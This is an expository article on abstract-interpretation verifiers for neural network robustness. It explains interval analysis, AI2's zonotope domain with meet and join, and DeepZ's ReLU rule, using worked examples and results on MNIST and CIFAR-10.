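# Abstract domains for neural network verification, from AI2 to DeepPoly

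## Proving that a network is robust: the problem and the method of over-approximation

Neural network verification applies methods for proving programs correct to trained neural networks. A verifier tries to prove a statement about a network's behaviour on a set of inputs, which is often infinite. Most work in the field concerns robustness, the property that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Image classifiers are often not robust. An attacker can alter the pixels of a correctly classified image so slightly that a person sees the same picture but the network assigns a new label. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

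In 2018 and 2019, the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich published three verifiers that prove robustness for image classifiers. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) described the first, DeepZ followed later that year, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presented DeepPoly. All three enclose the inputs to be verified in a simple geometric shape, carry the shape through the network layer by layer, and check whether everything in the final shape gets the same label. They differ in the shape they use and in how they carry it through the ReLU operation.

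### ReLU networks and local robustness

Each layer of the networks treated here has two steps. The affine step gives every neuron a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant, the bias. The activation step then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which replaces negative values with 0. A convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across an image, is also an affine step followed by an activation, so the same analysis covers it. The last layer has one neuron per label, and the network outputs the label whose neuron has the largest value.

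Without its ReLUs, the network would be a single affine function, and simple arithmetic would give its extreme values over a range of inputs. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input through) or inactive (it outputs 0). Fixing the state of every ReLU makes the network affine again, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and different inputs in the same small region can produce different combinations.

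Nobody can prove that such a classifier is correct. Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that a proof would need a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, and that we train networks because we lack such definitions. Robustness can be defined without one, because it requires only that the label of a given image stay the same for nearby images.

"Nearby" usually means within the L∞ ball of radius ε, the set of all images in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε. If a pixel has brightness 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, that pixel may take any value from 0.4 to 0.6, regardless of the other pixels' values. A network is locally robust on the ball if it gives the same label to every image in it. The same definition applies to other regions. In the brightening region of Gehr and colleagues, which has a parameter δ, every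 pixel at or above 1 − δ may rise to any value up to 1, independently of the others, while the remaining pixels keep their values.

Local robustness concerns only one image and its surroundings, so a proof for one handwritten 7 does not apply to another, and the network may give the wrong label throughout the region. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) also define a global version, which compares two copies of the network on every pair of nearby inputs. They could prove it only on small networks, because the second copy doubles the number of ReLUs and the inputs no longer lie in a small region. The three ETH verifiers work on the local property.

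Running the network on every image in a region can't prove robustness in practice, because even one region contains too many images. Gehr and colleagues give the example of an image of an 8 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Of its 784 pixels, 84 are bright enough for brightening with δ = 0.085 to affect them. With pixel values stored as 64-bit numbers, the region contains more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ images. A tester can sample from the region, or search it with an attack that follows the network's gradients towards a misclassification. Finding one misclassified image proves that the network is not robust there, but even a million failed attempts cover almost none of the region, so they can't prove that it is robust.

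### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never claims a property that is false, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that is true. In the lecture slides *Neural network verification by abstract interpretation*, soundness means that the property holds if the analysis returns "true", and completeness is the converse. A verifier that always answered "not proved" would be sound but useless. Always answering "proved" would make it complete, but it would also claim false properties, which is worse.

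When the ETH group began its work, the best-known sound and complete method was Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built to check aircraft software. Reluplex takes the negation of the property to be proved and searches the input region for a point that satisfies it. The search extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Each ReLU becomes a pair of variables, one for its input and one for its output. The algorithm lets these values temporarily violate the ReLU function and repairs them during the search. If five repairs of the same pair fail, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive, and searches both. It either finds a concrete input that violates the property or rules out every case.

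Splitting on all n ReLUs at the start would create 2ⁿ linear problems. Reluplex avoids most of them because each split tightens the bounds on other neurons, which settles the state of many other ReLUs. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. They tested the method on 45 networks, each with 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An earlier certification effort for the system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault in an encounter that was not simulated. Reluplex proved several properties and found a real counterexample to another.

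Reluplex's running time grew steeply with the size of the input region. At one of the input points Katz and colleagues tested, proving local robustness took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for 0.1. The solver also timed out on one of their ten safety properties, and on 4 of the 45 networks for another.

Some of this computation is unavoidable. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network meets given linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, as a network. If q1, q2 and q3 are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single ReLU can therefore compute "q1 or q2 or q3", and a network with one such ReLU per clause can encode any instance of 3-SAT. Unless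 P = NP, every complete method will take more than polynomial time on some networks.

That describes the worst case, and researchers have kept extending complete methods. By 2021, according to Albarghouthi, these methods had scaled to networks with around a hundred thousand ReLUs, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds a framework for convolutional networks on the Reluplex algorithm. In 2018, though, Reluplex took hours on networks of 1,200 neurons or more that AI2 handled in minutes. The ETH group achieved that speed by giving up completeness while keeping soundness.

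### Enclosing sets of values

The theory behind this trade is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing ordinary programs. Ideally, for a function f, here one step of a network, and a set X of inputs, a verifier would compute the exact set of outputs, T(X) = {f(x) : x ∈ X}. Because a computer cannot list the elements of X or T(X), abstract interpretation replaces both sets with shapes that can be described by a few numbers.

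An abstract domain is a family of such shapes. The simplest is the interval or Box domain, which stores one lower and one upper number per neuron. Each element a of a domain stands for a set of actual values, its concretization, written γ(a). The element "x1 between 0 and 2, x2 between 1 and 3", for instance, has as its concretization every point of that square. An abstract transformer, written T#, is a rule that maps a shape enclosing a step's inputs to a shape enclosing its outputs. The transformer is sound if, for every element a,

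T(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(T#(a)).

The second shape must contain every output that the real step can produce from a point in the first shape. It may contain other points too, and usually does.

If the transformer for each layer is sound, the analysis of the whole network is sound. When the shape after layer one contains every value that layer one can produce, a sound transformer for layer two gives a shape that contains every value that layer two can produce, and so on to the output. A verifier therefore needs one sound rule for the affine step and one for the ReLU. At the end, it checks whether every point of the final shape satisfies the property. If so, the real outputs do too, since they all lie inside the shape. A single pass through the network therefore covers every image in the region, even if there are 10¹¹⁵⁴ of them.

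If some point of the final shape violates the property, that point may be a real output or part of the excess, and the shape alone does not show which. Gehr and colleagues illustrate this with four input points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the function that sends (x1, x2) to (2·x1 − x2, x2). The property is that the first output is at least −2, which is true because the four real values are −1, 1, −1 and 2. The smallest box around the four points is the square from the last example, which also contains the corner (0, 3). The first output at that corner is −3, so the proof fails because of an input that was not in the original set.

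For this reason, a failed proof does not show that a network is vulnerable. An incomplete verifier returns either "proved" or "unknown", whereas Reluplex reports a failure together with an adversarial input that anyone can check by running the network on it. Papers compare these verifiers by verified robustness, the share of tested robustness properties that a verifier proves. For a sound verifier, this share is therefore a lower bound on the share of properties that are true. An attack that finds real adversarial examples gives an upper bound, and the properties that are neither proved nor refuted remain undecided.

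### Intervals

The Box domain needs only short rules. For an affine neuron y = v + w1·x1 + … + wn·xn, where each xj lies between lj and uj, the lower bound of y is v plus the sum of wj·lj over the positive weights and wj·uj over the negative ones. The upper bound uses the same formula with lj and uj swapped. If the input of a ReLU lies in [l, u], its output lies in [max(0, l), max(0, u)], because the function never decreases. Computing these bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice, once for the lower bounds and once for the upper.

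The starting shape is exact, since an L∞ ball is itself a box. Each rule is also exact on its own, because a neuron whose inputs can take every combination of values in their box reaches both ends of the interval that the rule returns. All the imprecision arises because, from the first layer on, the neurons depend on the same inputs and so no longer take every combination of values, and a box cannot represent this dependence. In Albarghouthi's smallest example, a network computes x + (−x), which is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] the interval rules put −x in [−1, 0] and the sum in [−1, 1].

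The running example from here on is a slightly larger network that Singh and colleagues use to explain DeepPoly. It classifies an image of two pixels, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and has two hidden layers of two neurons each and two outputs, x11 and x12. If the affine step and the ReLU of each neuron get separate variables, the network becomes a list of assignments. The table shows these assignments with the interval that the Box domain computes for each variable and, for comparison, its true range over all inputs.

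| Variable | Computed as | Interval | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | inputs | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| x3 | x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x4 | x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x5 | max(0, x3) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x6 | max(0, x4) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 | x5 + x6 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x8 | x5 − x6 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | max(0, x7) | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x10 | max(0, x8) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
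| x11 | x9 + x10 + 1 | [1, 7] | [1, 5] |
| x12 | x10 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 − x12 | | [−1, 7] | [1, 3] |

The property to prove is that x11 is greater than x12 for every pair of pixel values, so that the network gives all these images the same label. The property holds, since x11 − x12 is never less than 1. But interval analysis gives only the bounds −1 and 7 for this difference, and the proof fails because the lower bound is not positive.

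The value −1 comes from subtracting the largest x12, which is 2, from the smallest x11, which is 1. These values cannot occur together, because x11 is 1 only when x10 is 0, and x12 is 2 only when x10 is 2. The difference x11 − x12 is (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10, which simplifies to x9 + 1. If the verifier had simplified it before substituting the intervals, the interval [0, 4] for x9 would have given a difference between 1 and 5, and the proof would have succeeded without tighter intervals than those in the table.

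The upper bound is 7, but the true maximum is 3. Half of this gap again comes from x10. The other half comes from x7, for which the intervals allow the value 4. Reaching 4 would require x5 = 2, which happens only at x1 = x2 = 1, and x6 = 2, which happens only at x1 = 1, x2 = −1. When x3 and x4 are both positive, their sum is 2·x1, so x7 never exceeds 2. This loss of precision doesn't affect the property being checked here, but in a deeper network such excess carries into every later layer.

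Tighter intervals cannot make the proof work here. Even the true ranges of the two outputs, [1, 5] and [0, 2], overlap, and subtracting one from the other gives a lower bound of −1. So no method that describes each output by a separate interval can prove this property. Cancelling x10 by hand is easy in this network because x10 reaches both outputs directly with weight 1. In a real classifier, a neuron's influence on the outputs passes through several layers with different weights and further ReLUs, so a verifier has to record the dependence inside the shape itself as it goes.

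## AI2: zonotopes and a ReLU step built from generic operations

AI2 records the dependence between neurons by describing all of them in terms of the same unknowns. It mainly uses zonotopes, centrally symmetric shapes that program analysers had used for years before anyone applied them to neural networks.

### Zonotopes

For a layer with n neurons, a zonotope consists of n linear expressions, one per neuron, of the form

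x̂ = α0 + α1·ε1 + … + αp·εp.

The number α0 is the neuron's centre. Each εi is a noise symbol that can take any value between −1 and 1, and the coefficient αi measures how strongly the neuron depends on it. These symbols are unrelated to the radius ε of an L∞ ball. Each choice of values for all the symbols gives one point, and the zonotope's concretization is the set of all such points. A single neuron ranges over the interval α0 ± (|α1| + … + |αp|), which a verifier can compute directly from the coefficients.

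Zonotopes are more precise than boxes because neurons can share symbols. If x lies in [0, 1], its expression is 0.5 + 0.5·ε1, and the expression for −x is −0.5 − 0.5·ε1. Their sum is exactly 0, whereas interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1].

Zonotopes can represent the usual input regions exactly. An L∞ ball needs one noise symbol per pixel. In a brightening region, a pixel of value 0.95 that may rise to 1 becomes 0.975 + 0.025·ε1, and pixels too dark to change are constants. The starting zonotope for the image of an 8 with 84 bright pixels therefore has 84 noise symbols.

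Zonotopes also represent the output of affine layers exactly. If the points of a zonotope have the form M·ε + c, where ε is the vector of noise symbols, then the step x ↦ W·x + b sends them to (W·M)·ε + (W·c + b). The result is a zonotope over the same symbols that contains exactly the images of the original points. In the running example the pixels are ε1 and ε2, so x3 = ε1 + ε2 and x4 = ε1 − ε2. Box allows x3 and x4 to both equal 2, but the zonotope excludes this because x3 + x4 = 2·ε1, which never exceeds 2.

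The same holds for convolutions, once the filter is written as a matrix. Gehr and colleagues use the example of a 2×2 filter with weights 1, 0, −1 and 2, sliding over a 4×4 image. The image is flattened to a vector of 16 numbers and the output to a vector of 9, so the matrix has 9 rows and 16 columns. The first row has the four weights in columns 1, 2, 5 and 6, which correspond to the top left 2×2 patch, and zeros elsewhere. Each later row has the same weights, moved to the columns of the next patch.

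A zonotope must be symmetric about its centre, which limits the shapes it can take. For the four input points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) from the last section, the smallest box contains 9 points with whole-number coordinates, the zonotope that Gehr and colleagues choose contains 7, and the smallest convex polyhedron contains 5. Polyhedra need far more computation, however, and Gehr and colleagues report no results for them because the analysis took several days on their smallest networks.

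### ReLU and max pooling as case distinctions

AI2 first rewrites the network as a composition of what Gehr and colleagues call conditional affine transformations, or CAT functions, instead of using a special rule for each kind of layer. CAT functions are affine functions, case distinctions that choose between CAT functions, and compositions of CAT functions. The conditions in a case distinction can only compare two coordinates or compare one coordinate with 0.

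A ReLU layer with n neurons becomes n functions applied in turn, one for each neuron. If xi ≥ 0, the function for neuron i leaves the vector unchanged. If xi < 0, it multiplies the vector by the identity matrix with row i replaced by zeros, which sets xi to 0 and leaves the other entries unchanged.

Max pooling, which replaces each small block of an image with its largest value, needs more cases. A matrix first reorders the vector so that each block's values are adjacent. Then one function per block picks the maximum, with one case for each position where it could be. For a 2×2 block with the values 0, 1, 2 and −4, the third case applies because the third value is at least as large as the others. The matrix for that case keeps the 2 and deletes the rest.

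To carry a shape through a case distinction, a verifier needs two operations besides the affine step. The meet, written ⊓, takes a shape and a condition and returns a shape that contains every point of the original shape satisfying the condition. The join, written ⊔, takes two shapes and returns one that contains both. The abstract transformer for a case distinction meets the shape with each condition, applies that case's affine function to the result, and joins the outcomes. ReLU needs two meets and a join, and a 2×2 max pooling block needs four meets and a join of four shapes.

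AI2 works with any abstract domain that has sound versions of these operations. It takes its domains from Apron, an existing program analysis library, and can analyse the same network with boxes, zonotopes or polyhedra.

### One layer worked through

Gehr and colleagues illustrate the method on a one-layer network that applies ReLU to both coordinates of the function from the last section, (2·x1 − x2, x2). *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) uses the same example and adapts the zonotope construction to a probabilistic setting. Below, x1 and x2 are the two coordinates at the current step of the analysis, not the pixels of the running example.

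The input set is again the four points. The property is that the second output is at least as large as the first, so that all four inputs get label 2. In every row of the table, the second coordinate is 2 + 0.5·ε1 + 0.5·ε3, where ε1 and ε3 range over [−1, 1].

| Shape | Step that produces it | First coordinate | Range of ε2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z0 | encloses the four inputs | 1 + 0.5·ε1 + 0.5·ε2 | [−1, 1] |
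| z1 | affine step | 0.5·ε1 + ε2 − 0.5·ε3 | [−1, 1] |
| z2 | z1 ⊓ (x1 ≥ 0) | as z1 | [0, 1] |
| z3 | z1 ⊓ (x1 < 0) | as z1 | [−1, 0] |
| z4 | active case: z2 unchanged | as z1 | [0, 1] |
| z5 | inactive case: first coordinate of z3 set to 0 | 0 | (no longer appears) |
| z6 | z4 ⊔ z5 | as z1 | [0, 1] |
| z7 | ReLU on the second coordinate | as z1 | [0, 1] |

The affine step turns z0 into z1, a hexagon with corners (−1, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3), (−1, 3) and (−2, 2). Its first coordinate is always at least −2, which already proves the property that Box could not prove in the last section.

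AI2 next applies the ReLU to the first coordinate, which is negative for some points of z1 and positive for others. To split the hexagon, AI2 narrows the range of ε2 to [0, 1] for the active case and [−1, 0] for the inactive one. This isn't obviously allowed, because x1 ≥ 0 does not force ε2 to be at least 0. For example, x1 is 0 when ε1 = 1, ε2 = −1 and ε3 = −1.

The narrowed shape z2 still contains every point of z1 with x1 ≥ 0. Let a = 0.5·ε1 − 0.5·ε3 and b = x2 − 2 = 0.5·ε1 + 0.5·ε3, so that x1 = a + ε2. Since ε1 = a + b and ε3 = b − a must both stay within [−1, 1], a ranges from −(1 − |b|) to 1 − |b| for each fixed b. In z1, ε2 ranges from −1 to 1, so x1 ranges from −(2 − |b|) to 2 − |b|. In z2, ε2 ranges from 0 to 1, so x1 ranges from −(1 − |b|) to 2 − |b|. The upper end is the same and the lower end is at most 0, so no point with x1 ≥ 0 is lost. The troublesome setting above gives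 the point (0, 2), which z2 still contains because setting all three symbols to 0 gives the same point.

But z2 also contains points that an exact cut would remove. They have x1 between −(1 − |b|) and 0 and form a triangle with corners (0, 1), (0, 3) and (−1, 2). No zonotope can equal the exact result, because it is a pentagon, which is not symmetric about any centre as a zonotope must be.

In the inactive case, z3 has a matching triangle of excess on the other side. Setting the first coordinate to 0 removes this excess, because it flattens both z3 and the exact half of z1 onto the segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3). That segment lies inside z4, so the join can return z4. The second ReLU changes nothing because the second coordinate is always at least 1. The meet with x2 < 0 is therefore empty, and a join with an empty shape returns the other shape. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign is always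 exact in this way.

To check the property, AI2 looks for points of z7 where the second output is smaller than the first. Subtracting the first output's expression from the second's cancels ε1 and leaves 2 − ε2 + ε3. With ε2 at most 1 and ε3 at least −1, this is never below 0, so there are no such points and the proof succeeds. The proof has no margin, since two of the four real outputs are the ties (1, 1) and (2, 2). Box fails here because it puts the first output in [0, 3] and the second in [1, 3], which allows a difference of −2.

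The excess triangle is still in z7, so the analysis allows the output (−1, 2). A ReLU never outputs a negative number, but AI2 cannot prove that the first output is at least 0. Box proves this easily. The exact image of z1 under the layer has area 3, and z7 has area 4.

### Why the meet and the join lose precision

The example is small enough to find a good cut by hand, but in general there is no best one. For the meet, Gehr and colleagues cite *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* by Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2010), who note that the intersection of two zonotopes need not be a zonotope and may not even have a tightest zonotope around it. Ghorbal and colleagues keep the linear expressions unchanged and store extra constraints on the noise symbols. In the simplest version, each constraint is an interval for one symbol.

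This version sometimes works well and sometimes narrows nothing. In the program that Ghorbal and colleagues analyse, the quantity tested is 32.5 + 45·ε1 + 12.5·ε2. Requiring it to be at most 0 restricts ε1 to at most −0.444, but the opposite condition narrows neither symbol. On z1 the interval version would narrow nothing in either case, since ε2 can be −1 on one side of the cut and 1 on the other. The active case would then keep the whole hexagon, and the ReLU's output could apparently be as low as −2.

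The cut at ε2 = 0 does better, but only because z1 has two coordinates. Suppose the layer had a third neuron with value ε2. Then ε1 = 1, ε2 = −1, ε3 = −1 would give the point (0, 2, −1), which satisfies x1 ≥ 0 and which no other setting produces. Narrowing ε2 to [0, 1] would lose that point, making the analysis unsound. A verifier must therefore check the cut against every neuron in the layer before using it.

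The join raises a similar problem. Ghorbal and colleagues show that two zonotopes generally have no smallest common enclosure, only several minimal ones, so they use an approximation that treats one variable at a time. If a variable's coefficients for a noise symbol have the same sign in both zonotopes, the join keeps the one with the smaller absolute value. Otherwise it drops the symbol. A new noise symbol covers whatever is left over.

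This kind of join works badly for a ReLU. In the inactive case the neuron is the constant 0, so all its coefficients are 0. A join that keeps the smaller of each pair of coefficients would therefore drop every old noise symbol from the neuron's output and replace them all with one new symbol. The neuron would keep its range but lose its relations to the other neurons, which were the reason for using zonotopes. The worked example avoids this only because one of the two shapes lies inside the other.

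### Several zonotopes at once

The simplest way to avoid a bad join is to keep the zonotopes separate. AI2 can do this by tracking a set of zonotopes, which represents all the points in any of them. Splitting on a ReLU can turn one zonotope into two, and each later ReLU can split each of those again. After n unstable neurons (neurons whose input can be negative or positive), there could be 2ⁿ zonotopes, the same exponential growth that occurs in complete methods.

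AI2 therefore limits each set to N zonotopes, which gives a bounded powerset domain. When a set exceeds this limit, AI2 picks the two zonotopes whose bounding boxes have the closest centres and replaces them with their join, repeating this until the set is within the limit. Gehr and colleagues call the resulting domains Z2, Z4 and so on up to Z128.

Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give a small network that can be verified with two zonotopes but not with one. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its hidden neurons before the ReLU are h1 = 1 + x1 − 3·x2 and h2 = 1 + 3·x2. The score of the right class exceeds that of the wrong one by 4.2 − 2·max(0, h1) − 0.1·h2. The smallest true value of this margin is 0.1, at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. The ReLU step splits on the sign of h1, and the single zonotope that covers both halves also contains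 the point h1 = h2 = 2, which no input produces. The margin there is 0, so the proof fails. When the two halves stay separate, neither contains a point with a margin of 0 or less.

The running time is polynomial in N, so a user can raise N gradually to gain precision. With N = 64, however, the analysis can keep every case separate for at most six unstable neurons, because 2⁶ = 64, and after that it has to join cases. The fully connected networks in AI2's tests had up to 1,800 neurons, and the convolutional ones had up to 53,000.

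There is also no obvious way to choose N in advance. Anderson and colleagues' tool, Charon, learns from example problems when to use boxes or zonotopes and how many to allow. If the proof fails, it splits the input region in two and tries to verify each part.

### What AI2 proved in 2018

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each dataset they trained one convolutional network and seven fully connected ones, which ranged from 3×20 (3 layers of 20 neurons) to 9×200. They tested only brightening properties, 60 per dataset, one for each combination of 10 images and six values of δ between 0.001 and 0.085.

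On the 9×200 MNIST network, Box proved 11 of the 60 properties and none with δ above 0.005. One zonotope proved 43, including at least half of the properties at each δ. The gap was smaller on the CIFAR-10 network of the same size, where Box proved 25 and one zonotope proved 35. These are the clearest results in the paper because only the shape changed in each comparison.

The pattern was the same for convolutional networks. On MNIST, one zonotope proved 80% of the properties at both δ = 0.025 and δ = 0.045, where Box proved none. On CIFAR-10, the two shapes differed less and proved the same properties at the two largest values of δ. Each analysis took at most 1.5 minutes on MNIST and at most an hour on CIFAR-10. According to Gehr and colleagues, no earlier sound analyser could handle convolutional networks.

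Using more than one zonotope helped much less than switching from boxes to zonotopes. With 64 zonotopes, AI2 proved 45 of the 60 properties on the 9×200 MNIST network, against 43 with one. These figures conflict with the paper's statement that 64 zonotopes proved more properties than one did at each of four values of δ, which would require a total of at least 47, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The extra zonotopes clearly increased running time. On the fully connected MNIST networks, AI2 averaged less than 10 seconds per property with one zonotope, while the larger sets took up to a few minutes.

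Gehr and colleagues also ran Reluplex on the fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour per property. On networks of up to 600 neurons, the two tools proved roughly the same properties, but AI2 proved slightly more because Reluplex crashed on some properties. On larger networks, Reluplex mostly ran out of time. On the 6×200 network, it proved 3 of the 60 properties, while AI2 with 64 zonotopes proved 57. It proved none on the 9×200 network. Without the time limit, Reluplex often needed more than 24 hours for properties that AI2 had already proved.

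Reluplex did find counterexamples to some of the 9×200 properties, so some of the 15 that AI2 left open on that network are false.

The test set is so small that one image changes the result for a given δ by 10 percentage points. Brightening is also a mild perturbation, because few pixels may be able to change when δ is small. Verified robustness of 80% for brightening therefore can't be compared with the same figure for an L∞ ball. Later papers from the group used L∞ balls, and the comparison of AI2 with the newer tools comes from those papers.

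### Comparing defences

Gehr and colleagues also use AI2 to compare ways of training a network to resist attacks. The attack they use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes a direction in image space along which the network is likely to fail and takes a single step in that direction. They define the region for this attack as the line segment from the original image to the point δ steps along that direction. A line segment is a zonotope with one noise symbol, so AI2 represents it exactly.

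The AI2 paper trained the convolutional MNIST network in four ways. For each of 20 random images, it then searched for the largest δ at which AI2, using one zonotope, could prove the line robust.

| Network | What the training adds | Average verified δ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | 0.026 |
| GSS | a penalty for errors under the FGSM attack | 0.031 |
| Ensemble | the same, with attacks computed on other networks too | 0.042 |
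| MMSTV | attacks of several FGSM steps during training | 0.209 |

MMSTV training, named for its inventors' initials, gave the largest verified δ on all 20 images. The original network misclassified one image of a 0 as a 9 after an FGSM step of 0.3. On the same image, AI2 proved that the MMSTV network resists every step size from 0 to 0.3. The other two defences barely improved on the original network, consistent with earlier findings that such defences are not enough.

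These numbers are only lower bounds, and training might make a network easier to verify as well as harder to attack. Gehr and colleagues seem aware of this, since they write in a shorter account of AI2 that the defences produce networks that differ in how amenable they are to verification. The proofs also cover only one direction per image, which differs between networks because FGSM computes it from each network's gradients. An attacker who chose a different direction, or changed course after the first step, would be outside the proved region. Even so, the gap between 0.042 and 0.209 is large.

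### The fault in the ReLU step

Later in 2018, the ETH group behind AI2 criticised its treatment of ReLU. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018), which introduced DeepZ, calls it "slow and imprecise" and blames the join for both faults. In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues also criticise AI2's reliance on abstract domains made for general programs, which they say either do not scale to larger networks, as with polyhedra, or are too imprecise, as with zonotopes.

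AI2 is slow because it processes a layer one neuron at a time. For each unstable neuron, it splits the entire zonotope, including the expressions of all the other neurons, and then merges the two parts. Each ReLU changes the value of only one neuron, so in a layer of 200 neurons, the expressions of the other 199 could stay as they are.

The generic meet and join that made AI2 easy to build also make its ReLU step imprecise. They work for any case distinction, so they don't use the facts that a ReLU's two cases agree at 0 and that its output is never below 0 or below its input. This is how an output of −1 got into the worked example. DeepZ kept the zonotopes and replaced the split and merge with a single rule for ReLU.

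## DeepZ: a ReLU rule made for zonotopes

DeepZ's ReLU rule depends on the range [l, u] of the neuron's input x. If l > 0, the output copies the input's expression, and if u ≤ 0, the output is the constant 0. Both results are exact, as in AI2. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and no expression linear in the noise symbols can represent y = max(0, x) exactly, because the function bends at 0.

DeepZ encloses the ReLU's bend in a band between two parallel lines of slope λ. A zonotope can represent this band easily. Multiplying the neuron's existing expression by λ gives the slope, and one new noise symbol covers the distance between the lines.

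### The band with the smallest area

The vertical distance from the line y = λ·x up to the ReLU is max(0, x) − λ·x. For a slope λ between 0 and 1, this distance is 0 at x = 0 and grows towards both ends of the range, reaching λ·(−l) at x = l and (1 − λ)·u at x = u. The lower line of the band can therefore be y = λ·x, and the upper line must lie above it by the larger of the two end values. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound band this way. Slopes outside that range are also possible, but they only make the band taller.

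The two end values are equal when λ = u/(u − l), which is the slope of the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). For a smaller slope, the right end sets the height of the band, and for a larger slope, the left end does. The band is a parallelogram of width u − l, so its area is

(1 − λ)·u·(u − l) for λ ≤ u/(u − l), and

λ·(−l)·(u − l) for λ ≥ u/(u − l).

The first formula falls as λ grows and the second one rises, so both are smallest at λ = u/(u − l). Singh and colleagues choose this slope. The height of the band is then −u·l/(u − l). Writing μ for half of it, μ = −u·l/(2·(u − l)), the output's expression is

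y = λ·x + μ + μ·ε_new,

where ε_new is a noise symbol that no other neuron uses yet. Setting it to 1 gives the upper line and setting it to −1 gives the lower line.

For an input in [−2, 2], both λ and μ are 1/2, so y lies between 0.5·x and 0.5·x + 1. Its range is [−1, 2], although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. In general the range is [λ·l, u], which is wider than the [0, u] that the Box domain gives. The band between the two lines has area −u·l, twice that of the smallest convex shape around the ReLU, the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). But y keeps its dependence on every noise symbol in x, whereas AI2's join can lose this dependence.

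### One neuron at a time

The rule changes only the expression for y, and it is sound. For any real input in the region, some setting of the old noise symbols reproduces the values of all the layer's neurons before the ReLU. Under that setting, each unstable neuron's true output lies in its band, so some value of its own new symbol gives exactly that output. Since no two neurons share a new symbol, all these values can be chosen at once, and the new zonotope contains the layer's true output.

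DeepZ never narrows an old symbol, so it needs none of the checks that AI2's cut required, and it can process the neurons of a layer in any order or in parallel.

For a neuron whose expression has p noise symbols, the rule computes l and u by adding up p coefficients, multiplies the p coefficients by λ, and adds one new term, so its running time is linear in p. Singh and colleagues also considered minimizing the volume of the whole output zonotope instead of each neuron's area in the plane of its input and output. They rejected this because it takes too much computation and could not treat neurons separately.

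### The running example

In the running example, the two pixels are ε1 and ε2, and both first-layer ReLUs have inputs in [−2, 2]. DeepZ adds a new symbol for each ReLU, ε3 and ε4. The table shows the expressions at each step of the network, with the Box intervals for comparison.

| Variable | DeepZ expression | DeepZ range | Box interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | ε1 + ε2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x4 | ε1 − ε2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
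| x5 | 0.5 + 0.5·ε1 + 0.5·ε2 + 0.5·ε3 | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x6 | 0.5 + 0.5·ε1 − 0.5·ε2 + 0.5·ε4 | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 | 1 + ε1 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4 | [−1, 3] | [0, 4] |
| x8 | ε2 + 0.5·ε3 − 0.5·ε4 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | 1.125 + 0.75·ε1 + 0.375·ε3 + 0.375·ε4 + 0.375·ε5 | [−0.75, 3] | [0, 4] |
| x10 | 0.5 + 0.5·ε2 + 0.25·ε3 − 0.25·ε4 + 0.5·ε6 | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | 2.625 + 0.75·ε1 + 0.5·ε2 + 0.625·ε3 + 0.125·ε4 + 0.375·ε5 + 0.5·ε6 | [−0.25, 5.5] | [1, 7] |
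| x12 | same as x10 | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 − x12 | 2.125 + 0.75·ε1 + 0.375·ε3 + 0.375·ε4 + 0.375·ε5 | [0.25, 4] | [−1, 7] |

The input x7 lies in [−1, 3], so its ReLU has λ = 3/4 and μ = 3/8, which give the expression for x9 in the table. The input of the other second-layer ReLU, x8, lies in [−2, 2], so λ = μ = 1/2 again.

The difference x11 − x12 is at least 0.25, which proves the property that Box could not prove. This works even though the ranges of x11 and x12 overlap widely. The expression for x11 contains every term of x10 with the same coefficient, so subtracting x12, which equals x10, cancels them all, including 0.5·ε6, the error term from the ReLU rule at x10. The shared symbols make this cancellation automatic, so the verifier does not need to simplify x9 + x10 + 1 − x10 in advance. The terms would also cancel if x10 reached the outputs through further layers, as far as the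 later ReLU bands allow.

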